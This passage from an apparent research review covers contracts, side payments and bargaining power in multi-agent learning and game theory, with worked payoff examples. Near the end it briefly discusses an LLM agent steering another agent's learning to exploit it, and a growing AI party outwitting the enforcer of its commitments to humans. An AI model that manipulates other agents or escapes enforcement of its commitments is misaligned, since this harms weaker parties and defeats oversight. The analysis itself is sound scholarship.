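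The reasoning above suggests that adding contracts to the available set cannot lower welfare. Under any contract, the proposer must leave the others their fallback payoffs and can use signing payments to take the rest, so it prefers the available contract that produces the highest welfare. Adding more contracts cannot lower that maximum. This assumes that when a contract allows several equilibria, agents do not switch to a worse one as the contract space grows. For example, suppose that an enforcer misreads 20% of actions in the prisoner's dilemma, so that only payments above about 1.67 secure cooperation. If the contract space caps payments at 1.5, both players defect, but raising the cap to 2 makes full cooperation possible.

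Haupt and colleagues conclude that choosing a contract space is an exploration-exploitation problem rather than an incentive problem. A larger space contains better contracts, but learning agents may find it harder to search. Their result only compares one space with another, so it doesn't show how far a limited space falls short of the optimum.

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) study that shortfall in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. In their model, a contract's rules can depend only on which group of states the world is in, not on the exact state. They call a group "incontractible" if no single combination of actions is best in all its states. In Cleanup, for instance, an agent near the river should clear pollution when the water is dirty and pick apples when it is clean. If the contract's rules cannot depend on the pollution level, one rule has to cover both cases. They prove that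 under a condition called strict incontractibility, every set of rules leaves average welfare below the optimum, even if agents always reach the best equilibrium.

The proof assumes that, whatever the rules, there is some chance of a state in which none of the welfare-maximising action combinations is an equilibrium. A loss of welfare follows almost immediately from this condition, so the result's importance depends on how often the condition holds in practice. The model also requires agents to face the same game in all the states of a group, which excludes cases where agents notice a difference that cannot be written into the contract and adjust their behaviour. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not apply to complete contracts, or when unlimited transfers can depend on the right outcome. It therefore doesn't contradict Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, which assumes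 a much richer contract space.

The proposed remedy is to change the agents' objectives. If each agent maximises its own payoff plus $\lambda$ times total welfare, a large enough $\lambda$ makes the best outcome an equilibrium without any contract. In the background game, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers total welfare by 1, so cooperation becomes dominant only when $\lambda$ is greater than 1.

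Economists have disputed how much harm an incomplete description does. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole consider parties that cannot describe future states but can foresee their possible payoffs. They prove that such parties can do as well as if they could describe everything, as long as they cannot renegotiate later and the ideal contract is "welfare-neutral". Roughly, this means that the contract treats two states alike if they differ only in ways that do not affect anybody's payoffs. The parties can leave the details blank and fill them in when the time comes. Whether a gap in the wording causes a loss therefore depends on what the parties can foresee and later establish, as well as on what they can write at the start.

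### Transfers, breach and the single proposer

The penalty in the proof can be very large. With eight agents, a reward range of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, $K$ must exceed 800 for a single deviation. This bound is cautious, and a smaller penalty is often enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the formula gives 6, but any penalty above 1 works. In a simulation, the environment can subtract any number from an agent's reward. But an agent that pays from a real account can lose only what it has, so a penalty may not be able to deter it from a very profitable deviation.

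*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) develops a general method for an outside party to find the smallest payments that make agents cooperate. According to the paper, no such method existed before, and researchers studying sequential social dilemmas usually ignore how much they alter the agents' rewards. In a simple coin-collecting game, hand-written payment rules inspired by Christoffersen and colleagues' method achieved significantly lower welfare than the paper's method for the same amount of subsidy.

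Agents must also be able to transfer reward, and a unit of reward must be worth the same to each of them. Otherwise, an agent that loses under the best joint policy may refuse to sign, because nobody can compensate it. An agent whose reward is a user's satisfaction rating, for example, cannot hand part of that rating to another agent.

Agents in the model also cannot breach the contract, because the environment collects every payment. Less reliable enforcement can still work if the payment is large enough. If the enforcer collects a payment of $x$ from a defector with probability $c$, the defector's expected payment is $cx$. A payment of 1.5 therefore deters defection only if the enforcer collects more than two thirds of the time.

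The theorem also depends on having a single proposer, and Christoffersen and colleagues give a counterexample with two.

### Gifts and promised actions

Contracts are easy to confuse with gifts, which also move reward between agents without changing the total. With gifting, an agent decides during play whether to give away some of its reward. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, study games in which each of $N$ agents chooses a gift $g_i \ge 0$ at the same time as its ordinary action. The others share the gift equally, so agent $i$'s payoff changes by

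$$-g_i + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} g_j$$

An agent's gift does not affect what it receives in the same round, so withholding a gift of $g_i$ always leaves it better off by that amount. No agent therefore gives anything in equilibrium, and Wang and colleagues prove that allowing gifts does not change the pure-strategy equilibria of a one-shot game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players still defect. A player might announce that it will reward cooperation with a gift, but when the time comes it does better by keeping the reward, a choice that a contract removes. Repeated games can gain new equilibria, because an agent can make its later actions depend on whether it has received a gift.

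Gifts can still affect which existing equilibrium learners reach. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of deep Q-learning agents on several versions of Stag Hunt, with 1,024 random starting points for each. When an agent that hunted alone lost 6, gifting raised the share of runs that ended with both agents hunting from 8.6% to 21.4%. When it lost only 2, gifting slightly lowered the share, from 25.4% to 22.0%. They suggest that gifts early in training reduce the risk of hunting, but an agent receives the gift whether or not it hunts, so the gift doesn't by itself make hunting the better choice.

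Agents can also commit to actions instead of payments. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020), each agent can name a partner at every step, the action it promises to take, and the action it wants in return. If two agents' offers match, the environment blocks every other action for both of them. Two players in the prisoner's dilemma could use this to exchange promises to cooperate, without having to work out a suitable penalty.

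An agreement that only fixes actions does not compensate anyone, however. Suppose the best joint action gives one agent 5 and the other 0, while each gets 1 without an agreement. The second agent would refuse to commit to that action, but it would sign a contract that also required the first agent to pay it 2, because the payoffs would then be 3 and 2.

The agreements that Hughes and colleagues study also involve only two of the three players, in a game where the total payoff is fixed. Each player gets a third if nobody forms an alliance, but if two players do, they get half each and the other gets nothing. The allies' gain comes entirely from the outsider's loss, so total welfare stays the same. Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by requiring every agent in the game to accept the contract.

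In a later version of their method, Hughes and colleagues let the agents break their promises. An agent that doesn't take the promised action within six steps loses 1. As with the payment of 1.5, it can defect and accept the penalty. But the other party doesn't receive the 1, so each penalty reduces welfare.

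## Theory: why freely made side payments can fail

The guarantee in the previous section depends on one agent being the only one who can propose. Without a designer to assign that right, any agent might offer the others a side payment, which is a transfer of reward that depends on the actions taken. Many economists have expected such free bargaining to reach an efficient outcome anyway. When reward is transferable, an efficient outcome is one that maximises welfare.

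### The Coase theorem

The expectation goes back to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that if people can bargain without cost, they will agree on an efficient outcome even when one party's activity harms another. Medema (2020) traces the name "Coase theorem" to a 1966 textbook by George Stigler and warns that any statement of the theorem is problematic. Some economists treat it as the starting point for policy on pollution and similar harms, while others think it applies only to an imaginary world without transaction costs. Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, list five premises:

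- Property rights are perfect.
- Contracts are perfectly enforceable.
- Transaction costs are zero.
- Everybody knows everybody's preferences.
- The parties are rational.

If all five hold, the initial allocation of rights affects who gets what, but not whether the outcome is efficient. (Bar-Gill and Engel tested the first premise in an experiment and found that property rights had only a limited effect on efficiency.)

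Suppose a steel mill gains 3 from a process that costs a nearby laundry 5. If the mill has the right to pollute, the laundry can pay it 4 to stop, which leaves both better off by 1. If the laundry has the right to clean air, the pollution also stops, because the mill would have to pay at least 5 for permission and gains only 3 from polluting.

Only the mill's action matters here. In a social dilemma, however, each party's action affects the other, and each may want to use payments to influence the other.

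### When both players make offers

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) studies this case while keeping contracts binding, information complete and bargaining free. In its model, all players announce promises at the same time. A promise can specify a different payment for every combination of actions, but players can only promise to give reward away, not demand it. The players then see all the promises and choose their actions.

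Their main example is a public good, which both players can use no matter who pays for it. Contributing costs the contributor 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player, and the second is worth another 3 to each. A lone contributor therefore gets 4 − 5 = −1, and if both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
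| **Row defects** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which greed ($T - R$) is 2 and fear ($P - S$) is 1. Welfare is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if only one does and 0 if neither does.

Coase's reasoning seems to solve it. If Row cooperates, Column gains 2 by defecting and costs Row 3, so Row should be willing to pay Column 2 for cooperating. Column should be willing to pay Row 2 for the same reason. If both make this promise, the payoffs become:

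| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Neither player can now gain by defecting. The trouble comes one stage earlier, when the players choose their promises. Suppose Column promises 2 for Row's cooperation, but Row promises Column 1.1 for every contribution, including Row's own:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
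|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Row defects** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

If Row cooperates, it receives 2 from Column but has to hand back 1.1. The remaining 0.9 is less than Row gains by defecting, whatever Column does, so Row has committed itself to defecting. Column would normally lose 1 by cooperating against a defector, but Row's payment of 1.1 more than makes up for that. In the only equilibrium, Row defects and Column cooperates. Row gets 2.9 instead of 2, and welfare falls from 4 to 3.

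Jackson and Wilkie note that real donors do offer to match "any contributions", including their own, so a promise to pay for one's own contribution is less contrived than it may look.

Column can't prevent this with a different promise, because Row can always promise to return whatever Column offers and then add its own payments on top. Each player can therefore secure close to its solo payoff, which is what it could get if it alone could make promises. Here the solo payoff is 3, because Row can collect $T = 4$ by defecting and pay Column just over $P - S = 1$ to cooperate anyway. Giving both players at least 3 would take a total of 6, but the game never yields more than 4. Jackson and Wilkie show that the only equilibria are inefficient ones in which the players randomise over their promises.

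Exploiting the other player in this way yields almost $T - (P - S)$, which is more than $R$ exactly when greed exceeds fear. In that case, free side payments cannot support mutual cooperation in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma. In the background game, greed and fear are both 1, and the solo payoff is −1, the same as the payoff from mutual cooperation. That game meets Jackson and Wilkie's full condition, so it has an equilibrium in which both players cooperate. The two games have the same payoff ordering and dominant action, but free side payments can support cooperation in only one of them.

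Side payments can also destroy a good outcome that already existed. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with an unequal version of Chicken. If Row swerves and Column goes straight, Row gets 1 and Column gets 2. If Row goes straight and Column swerves, Row gets 2 and Column gets 0. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if both go straight. Row can promise to pay Column 20 if Row swerves and Column goes straight. Going straight is then dominant for Row, so Column swerves. Row never has to pay, and its payoff rises from 1 to 2 while total welfare falls from 3 to 2.

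### Why a third player helps

With two players, each can cancel the other's commitments. Row might promise to pay Column a large sum $M$ if Row defects, but Column can then promise to pay $M$ back. Jackson and Wilkie show that cancelling no longer works with three players. If player 1 promises to pay each of the other two $M$ for its own defection, player 2 would have to promise player 1 $2M$ to cancel the penalty, but would receive only $M$.

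With three or more players, any outcome that leaves everybody at least as well off as they would be in some equilibrium of the original game can be an equilibrium of the game with promises. The players go back to the original equilibrium if somebody fails to make the right promise. Two players can get the same result by adding a third party who takes no action in the game, much as they might put deposits in escrow.

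This is only a possibility result, because every equilibrium of the original game also survives, so three players in a social dilemma may still all defect. The result also assumes that players do not coordinate their deviations. If all but one of the players act together, they can cancel the remaining player's promises, and the two-player problem returns.

### Restricting the offers

Earlier work was more optimistic about side payments. In the economist Hal Varian's compensation mechanism, which researchers later tested with people, players first offer to pay one another for cooperating and then choose their actions. Jackson and Wilkie attribute their disagreement with Varian and related authors to differences in which offers the models allow. In those earlier models, players can make or match payments only in proportion to what the others do, so Row cannot pay Column for Row's own contribution.

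With that restriction, the promises of 2 can be an equilibrium of the public-goods game. Suppose a player who is indifferent between the two actions cooperates. If Row lowers its offer to 1.9 while Column still offers 2, Row goes on cooperating but Column does better by defecting, so Row's payoff falls from 2 to 1. If Row offers more than 2, it gives away reward without changing Column's action.

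Something must impose the restriction, however, because both players would gain by breaking it and the forbidden promise is about as simple as the permitted one. Jackson and Wilkie therefore see their result as explaining why institutions that limit contracts emerge.

### Requiring consent

Another reply is to let players refuse payments. Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, uses the same public-goods payoffs to prove that a simple right of refusal is not enough. However the players divide the 4 from mutual cooperation, one of them gets at most 2. Suppose it is Row. Row would get 4 by defecting against a cooperator, and only a payment to Column that Column has agreed to accept can deter this. Row can exploit that agreement by refusing all payments from Column and promising Column just 1.5 if Row defects and Column cooperates. In the only equilibrium that follows,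 Row defects and Column cooperates, which gives Row 2.5 and Column 0.5.

Yamada's solution is to link the contracts, so that all payments lapse unless every player accepts every payment. Each player accepts only if the others have made exactly the expected offers. If Row promises something different, Column refuses, all payments lapse and both defect. Row then gets 0, so it has no reason to change its promise. Any division of the 4 that gives each player at least 0 can be an equilibrium. This holds even if players cannot promise more than they earn, provided that nobody's final payoff is negative. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by making an offer if each expects the other to refuse everything.

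In *Efficiency in strategic form games*, Li and Schweinzer have a randomly chosen player propose one rule for sharing the total payoff in every outcome, and the rule applies only if everybody accepts. The simplest rule is an equal split. In the public-goods game, a lone defector would pay the cooperator 2.5, leaving each with 1.5. Both players then get 2 if both cooperate, 1.5 if one does and 0 if neither does, so cooperation is dominant. Jackson and Wilkie also mention equal division, as a contract that can withstand later promises. Under an equal split, neither player gets more than 2 in any outcome, and a promise can only give away the promiser's own reward, so neither player can raise their own payoff above 2 by making a further promise.

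### Staying out of the talks

The right to refuse a contract is different from the right to stay away while others sign one. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen compare negotiations with compulsory and voluntary participation. With two players, every equilibrium that meets their consistency requirement is efficient in both cases. With more than two players and voluntary participation, in some situations every such equilibrium is inefficient.

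Freely made side payments can fail because of free-riding. Suppose three agents can each contribute to a public good at a cost of 5, and each contribution is worth 3 to every agent. Without a contract, nobody contributes and all get 0. If all three sign a contract to contribute, each gets 9 − 5 = 4. But if one stays out and the other two still sign, those two get 6 − 5 = 1 each and the one who stayed out gets 6.

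The two remaining agents prefer a payoff of 1 to 0, so they sign the contract. The third agent can foresee this and stays out, so welfare is 8 instead of 12. If participation were compulsory and the contract needed everyone's consent, an agent that refused would get 0, so it would accept and get 4.

This seems to conflict with Jackson and Wilkie's finding that a third player helps. Their cooperative equilibria rely on everyone going back to the bad outcome if one player fails to make the right promise. In the example above, the other two players have no reason to do that, because they still gain from an agreement between themselves.

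### Small promises in rounds

Geffner and colleagues also consider letting any player cancel all the promises after seeing them. This would solve the problem, but they consider it unrealistic because players could nullify other people's binding contracts. They instead limit the size of promises. In each round, every player may promise to give other players or destroy at most a small amount $\delta$ in any outcome. The promises are public and permanent. Another round follows only if everyone agrees. Otherwise, the players choose their actions under the promises made so far.

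One of their examples has these payoffs:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

The only equilibrium is (A,A), although (B,B) has a total payoff of 7. With unlimited promises, player 1 has no reason to share this gain fairly. If player 1 plays B, player 2 gets −2 by playing A and −3 by playing B, so player 1 can make (B,B) an equilibrium by promising to pay player 2 just 1 for playing B. Player 2 would then get −2, compared with 0 without any promises.

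Now suppose each player can promise at most 1 per round. In each of six rounds, player 1 promises another 1 to player 2 if both play B. The payoffs at (B,B) change as follows:

| Rounds completed | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −3 |
| 1 | 9 | −2 |
| 2 | 8 | −1 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |

The players then stop and play (B,B). If either player departs from this plan, both end the talks immediately and play (A,A). Player 1 would like to stop promising after the first round, but it would then get 0 instead of 4. The threat is credible because a player who switches away from (A,A) while the other stays loses 2, and the cap keeps a single round of unexpected promises from outweighing that loss.

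The general theorem covers any finite game with a non-degenerate equilibrium, roughly one that small changes in the payoffs do not destroy. If a division of the maximum welfare gives every player strictly more than this equilibrium does, then for some cap $\delta$ the game with rounds of promises has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that produces exactly that division. A smaller cap requires more rounds.

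Another of the paper's examples shows why the condition on the equilibrium matters. Both players get 5 in an equilibrium that depends on player 1 being exactly indifferent between two actions, though they could each get 6 in another outcome. However small the cap, player 1 can break this indifference in the first round and then end the talks. Player 1 then gets 9 and player 2 gets 2.

The theorem also does not guarantee that players will reach the efficient equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that the plans may be too intricate for agents to discover, that players may disagree about which division to aim for, and that the extra stage may create new inefficient equilibria. In the example, player 1 would prefer to stop after four rounds, with payoffs of 6 and 1, and another equilibrium could support that outcome. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default division for players who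 have not agreed on one, and point out that a player can limit the damage by ending the talks after the first round. They also cite evidence that rational players tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their incentives are aligned. That evidence offers little reassurance about independent learners, which often end up defecting even when a cooperative equilibrium exists. In this example, player 2's payoff does not rise above its original level until the fourth promise.

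### Taking turns, and the single proposer

Jackson and Wilkie argue that it makes little difference whether players announce their promises together or in turn, as long as each can still respond to the other. In the public-goods game, both would still hold out for 3. A fixed order of offers is efficient in this game, although they expected it to be inefficient too.

Suppose Row makes its promises first and Column has the last word. Column can cancel Row's promises and secure almost 3 by exploiting Row, so Row can hope for at most 1. It does best by making cooperation slightly more attractive to Column than exploitation. Row therefore promises 1.1 if both cooperate, and 3.2 if Row defects while Column cooperates. Column replies with a promise of 1.1 if Column defects while Row cooperates:

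| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 0.9, 3.1 | 0.1, 2.9 |
| **Row defects** | 0.8, 2.2 | 0, 0 |

Cooperation is now dominant for both players. Row gets close to 1, Column gets slightly more than 3, and welfare is 4. *Alternate contracts for side payments* reports the related general result that, with two players, alternating offers preserve more efficient equilibria of a certain type than simultaneous offers do.

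*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* includes a counterexample in which two agents take turns proposing contracts and welfare is lost. The first proposer has to allow for what the second can still change, so it may prefer a smaller total if it keeps more for itself. The example is doubtful, though, because the first agent appears to earn more from a contract for mutual cooperation under which the second pays it 1. Jackson and Wilkie's analysis of simultaneous offers is firmer evidence that adding a second proposer can undo the guarantee.

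Their result is consistent with the single-proposer theorem because the two models give agents different powers. A single proposer can demand payments as well as offer them, and nobody can add to its contract afterwards. It takes the whole surplus, so it gains from making the total as large as possible. A player who can only promise payments has no way to charge the other for the benefits of cooperation, so it may gain more from exploiting the other player. In the public-goods game, the rules lead to these results, ignoring the tiny margins that break ties:

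| Rule | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Row may promise payments | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both promise payments at once, without limits | varies | varies | below 4 |
| Each may pay only for the other's cooperation | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Row promises first, Column second | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Row proposes a full contract, Column accepts or refuses | 4 | 0 | 4 |

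The last three rules all produce full cooperation, but Row's share of the 4 ranges from a quarter to everything.

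## Theory: how unequal power changes the terms and the outcome

A sole proposer takes the whole surplus even when the players are identical. In the background game, Row can propose a contract that fines defectors 1.5 and also requires Column to pay Row 1 for signing. Both players then cooperate, but Row ends with 0 and Column with −2, which is no more than Column would get by refusing. Christoffersen and colleagues see no problem with this split when a fleet of robots only has to coordinate on locations, but consider it clearly unfair in other settings.

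The right to propose is one of four sources of power:

- Payoffs: an agent may earn more than the other when both cooperate.
- Fallback: it may have less to lose if the talks fail.
- The right to propose: it may be the only one that can make an offer.
- Ability: it may be more patient, or better at influencing what the other learns to do.

### A game between unequal players

Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, give an example in which the two players have different payoffs:

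| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 10, 13 | 2, 15 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 13, 2 | 7, 6 |

Player 1 gains 3 by defecting against a cooperator and 5 by defecting against a defector. For player 2, the gains are 2 and 4. If defectors pay a fine to the other player, cooperation becomes dominant for both only if player 1's fine exceeds 5 and player 2's exceeds 4. But if player 1's fine ensures that it cooperates, a fine just above 2 is enough to make player 2 cooperate too.

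Welfare is 23 under mutual cooperation and 13 under mutual defection, so the surplus is 10. The fines secure cooperation, and a signing payment decides who gets the surplus:

| Terms | Signing payment | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 proposes | player 2 pays 7 | 17 | 6 |
| Player 2 proposes | player 1 pays 3 | 7 | 16 |
| Equal split of the surplus | player 2 pays 2 | 12 | 11 |
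| Fines only | none | 10 | 13 |

With fines only, player 2 gains 7 from the contract and player 1 gains 3, because player 2 earns more when both cooperate. Signing payments remove this advantage. An equal split of the gains depends only on the total payoff and the two fallback payoffs, so player 2 has to give player 1 part of what it earns.

### How bargaining divides the surplus

A single offer that the other side can only accept or refuse is an extreme case. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, leave one-sided offers out of their survey because they give all the bargaining power to one party. For cases in between, economists often use a solution that John Nash proposed in 1950, which maximises the product of the players' gains over their fallback payoffs. A later version gives the gains unequal weights:

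$$(u_1 - d_1)^{w}\,(u_2 - d_2)^{1-w}$$

Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff under the agreement, $d_i$ is its fallback payoff, and $w$ is player 1's bargaining weight, a number between 0 and 1. If the players can transfer reward freely, player 1 gets a fraction $w$ of the surplus. In the example, this means

$$u_1 = 7 + 10w, \qquad u_2 = 6 + 10(1-w)$$

Equal weights lead to 12 and 11. As $w$ approaches 1 or 0, the payoffs approach those when player 1 or player 2 proposes.

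The formula does not explain where the weights come from. In a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, they come from patience. The players take turns to propose a division, and whoever refuses an offer makes the next one. Each round of delay multiplies the value of an agreement by $\gamma_1$ for player 1 and $\gamma_2$ for player 2. Let $x$ be the share of the surplus that player 1 keeps when it makes the offer, and $y$ the share that player 2 keeps when it does. Each offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

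$$1 - x = \gamma_2\, y, \qquad 1 - y = \gamma_1\, x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{1-\gamma_2}{1-\gamma_1\gamma_2}$$

If both discount factors are 0.9, player 1 gets 53% of the surplus by going first. If player 2's discount factor falls to 0.8, player 1 gets 71%. As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears, but player 1's share in the second case still approaches 68% because it is more patient. This share is its weight $w$ in Nash's formula.

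The model's result depends on its assumptions. If each player loses a fixed amount per round of delay instead of a percentage, a small difference between their losses can determine almost the entire split. Binmore and his co-authors report that a first proposer who loses less per round than the other player gets the whole surplus, while one who loses more gets only the amount the other player loses in one round. Players in a social dilemma may also keep playing the game while they negotiate. Busch and Wen (1995) show in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* that bargaining can then have several equilibria.

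Language models respond to differences in patience less than the theory predicts. In the simulated supply negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers with a discount factor of 0.9 got 71% of the surplus against sellers with a discount factor of 0.4, about 20 percentage points less than predicted. Buyers with a discount factor of 0.7 got 51% against sellers with 0.9, about twice the predicted share.

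### When one side prefers conflict

If player 1's mutual-defection payoff rises from 7 to 12 and the other payoffs stay the same, player 1 prefers mutual defection, which gives it 12, to mutual cooperation without a payment, which gives it 10. The game is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma for player 1, although mutual cooperation still produces the most total welfare, 23 compared with 18 under mutual defection. Fines alone cannot help, however large, because player 1 would refuse a contract that left it with 10. It signs only if player 2 pays it at least 2.

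| | Player 1's fallback is 7 | Player 1's fallback is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus | 10 | 5 |
| Player 1 proposes | 17, 6 | 17, 6 |
| Player 2 proposes | 7, 16 | 12, 11 |
| Equal split | 12, 11 | 14.5, 8.5 |

The better fallback doesn't raise player 1's payoff when player 1 proposes, because player 1 already takes everything above player 2's fallback. It raises that payoff by 5 when player 2 proposes and by 2.5 when they split the surplus equally. A good fallback therefore helps an agent most when it has to respond to other agents' offers.

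Christoffersen and colleagues study a driving game with the same structure. An ambulance stuck behind a line of cars loses 100 for each step of delay, while each car loses only 1. Welfare is highest if the cars let the ambulance pass, but that would delay them, so the ambulance has to pay them.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports an even more one-sided negotiation. Two copies of the language model GPT-4.1 played a board game in which one needed a chip from the other, which needed nothing in return. The agent with the chip demanded 20 points for it, and they settled on 18. This single transcript illustrates aggressive bargaining and is not an average result.

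### When power costs welfare

In these examples, unequal power changes how the total reward is divided but not its size, because the proposer benefits from making the total as large as possible. This no longer holds if the weaker party cannot make the required transfer. In the modified game, if player 2 has no reward to transfer at signing, player 1 will not sign, and welfare stays at 18. Player 2 would earn 13 from cooperating, so a contract that collects the transfer later would solve the problem, but only if the enforcer can take it from those earnings.

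Capping transfers can have the same effect, and a cap of 1 on signing payments would also prevent a contract in the modified game. In a long repeated game, a powerful agent may take its share by demanding the right to defect in some rounds. For example, with the original payoffs and a ban on every payment except fines for breaking the agreement, player 1 can propose that player 2 always cooperate while player 1 defects in seven rounds out of every eleven. Player 2 then averages exactly its fallback of 6, while player 1 averages about 11.9. The ban reduces welfare from 23 to 17.9, and player 2 gains nothing from it.

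Power also reduces welfare when a strong party spends resources to worsen the other's fallback before the talks. Suppose player 1 can spend 3 to reduce player 2's fallback from 6 to 2. As proposer, it would then get 21 from the contract and keep 18 after the expense, compared with 17 if it spent nothing. Player 2 would get 2 instead of 6, and welfare would fall from 23 to 20.

Sometimes a threat is enough. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to situations in which threats matter. Each player first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and those commitments determine the fallback payoffs. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that when players can make side payments, Nash's solution coincides with those that several other theorists had proposed. They split the game into a cooperative part, in which the players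 maximise their total, and a competitive part, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If $W^*$ is the highest possible total, the payoffs are

$$u_1 = \frac{W^* + v}{2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{W^* - v}{2}$$

where $v$ is the value of a contest in which player 1 tries to maximise the difference $u_1 - u_2$ and player 2 tries to minimise it. In the original example, both defect in this contest, so $v = 7 - 6 = 1$ and the payoffs are 12 and 11, the same as an equal split. Now give player 1 a harmful action that always leaves it with 5 and player 2 with 0. The difference rises to 5 and the payoffs become 14 and 9. Player 1 would lose 2 by carrying out the threat instead of defecting, but player 2 would lose 6, so the threat improves player 1's terms.

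The players reach an agreement, so player 1 never carries out the threat, and welfare remains 23. But the solution gives agents a reason to acquire ways of hurting one another. Vanessa Kosoy made this objection in a reply to Diffractor's AI Alignment Forum post *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* (2022), calling it a terrible idea to adopt such a solution automatically. Diffractor later wrote a post about solutions that depend less on threats. Nash's model also requires threats to be binding, since player 1 would rather defect than carry this one out. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts.

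*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses weighted Nash bargaining to model humans and far more capable AI systems. Bargaining guarantees the weaker side only what it would get without an agreement, which may be worse than what it had before the two sides met. For instance, if player 2 would get 8 in a world without player 1 but gets 6 when both defect, it will accept a contract that leaves it with 6. This agreement is peaceful and efficient, but player 2 is still worse off than it would be without player 1.

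Mohseni also considers a party whose power is growing. Suppose a new technology would raise the total under cooperation from 23 to 25, but also raise player 1's fallback from 7 to 12. If the players always split the surplus equally, player 2's payoff would fall from 11 to 9.5, so it would block the technology if it could. Both players would be better off than without the technology if they signed a contract beforehand that gave player 1 13 and player 2 12. Without enforcement, player 1 could not credibly promise to honour the contract, because it could get 15.5 by renegotiating afterwards. Mohseni therefore recommends making such commitments while the weaker side can still block the change. Enforcing them is difficult because the party gaining power may later be able to outwit the enforcer.

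### Extortion in the repeated game

An agent can also exploit another without a contract. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can make its gain over the mutual-defection payoff a fixed multiple of the other player's gain, whatever the other does. They call this multiple the extortion factor.

The background game offers a simple example. After each round in which Column cooperates, Row cooperates with probability 5/7. After each round in which Column defects, Row defects. If Column cooperates in a fraction $q$ of rounds, Row therefore cooperates in a fraction $5q/7$. In this game, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, so their average payoffs are

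$$V_{\text{Row}} = -2 - \tfrac{5}{7}q + 2q = -2 + \tfrac{9}{7}q, \qquad V_{\text{Column}} = -2 - q + \tfrac{10}{7}q = -2 + \tfrac{3}{7}q$$

Row always gains three times as much as Column. Column still does best by always cooperating, which gives it about −1.57 and Row about −0.71. If Row cooperates less often after Column cooperates, Row's payoff can approach −0.5 while Column's approaches −2. Row cannot go further, because Column would then do better by defecting.

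A sole proposer in the same game gets 0 and leaves the other player with −2. It does better than an extortioner because it takes its share as a payment, while an extortioner has to defect some of the time, which reduces total welfare from −2 to about −2.29 in this example. A contract could recover the lost 0.29, but Column would still be in a weak position because its fallback is now its payoff under extortion. Splitting the 0.29 equally would give Row −0.57 and Column −1.43.

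Press and Dyson argue that an opponent that only adapts to raise its own score will give in to extortion. In their simulations, which used different payoffs and an extortion factor of 5, such an opponent always ended up at the point best for the extortioner, but they did not prove that this must happen. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2021) reports that adapting opponents reach the same final state even with large learning steps. But according to *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013), reinforcement learners will generally not adopt the behaviour that extortioners exploit. Differences in the learners' patience may partly explain the disagreement. In the example, Column loses 1 by cooperating now and gains 10/7 on average in the next round, so giving in is worthwhile only if its discount factor is above 0.7.

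A more able agent can sometimes do better still. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one language-model agent learned to steer another's learning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It averaged 3.96, more than any extortion strategy of Press and Dyson's type could get. Its opponent averaged 0.1, less than it would have got from mutual defection. The agent first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady so that the opponent kept cooperating, and finally reduced it further.

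An opponent can refuse to cooperate if it expects the extortioner to change its strategy in response. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Refusing hurts both players, and it helps the refuser only if the extortioner then lowers its demand. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* warns that if both players reason this way, both may refuse to give in and end with very low scores.

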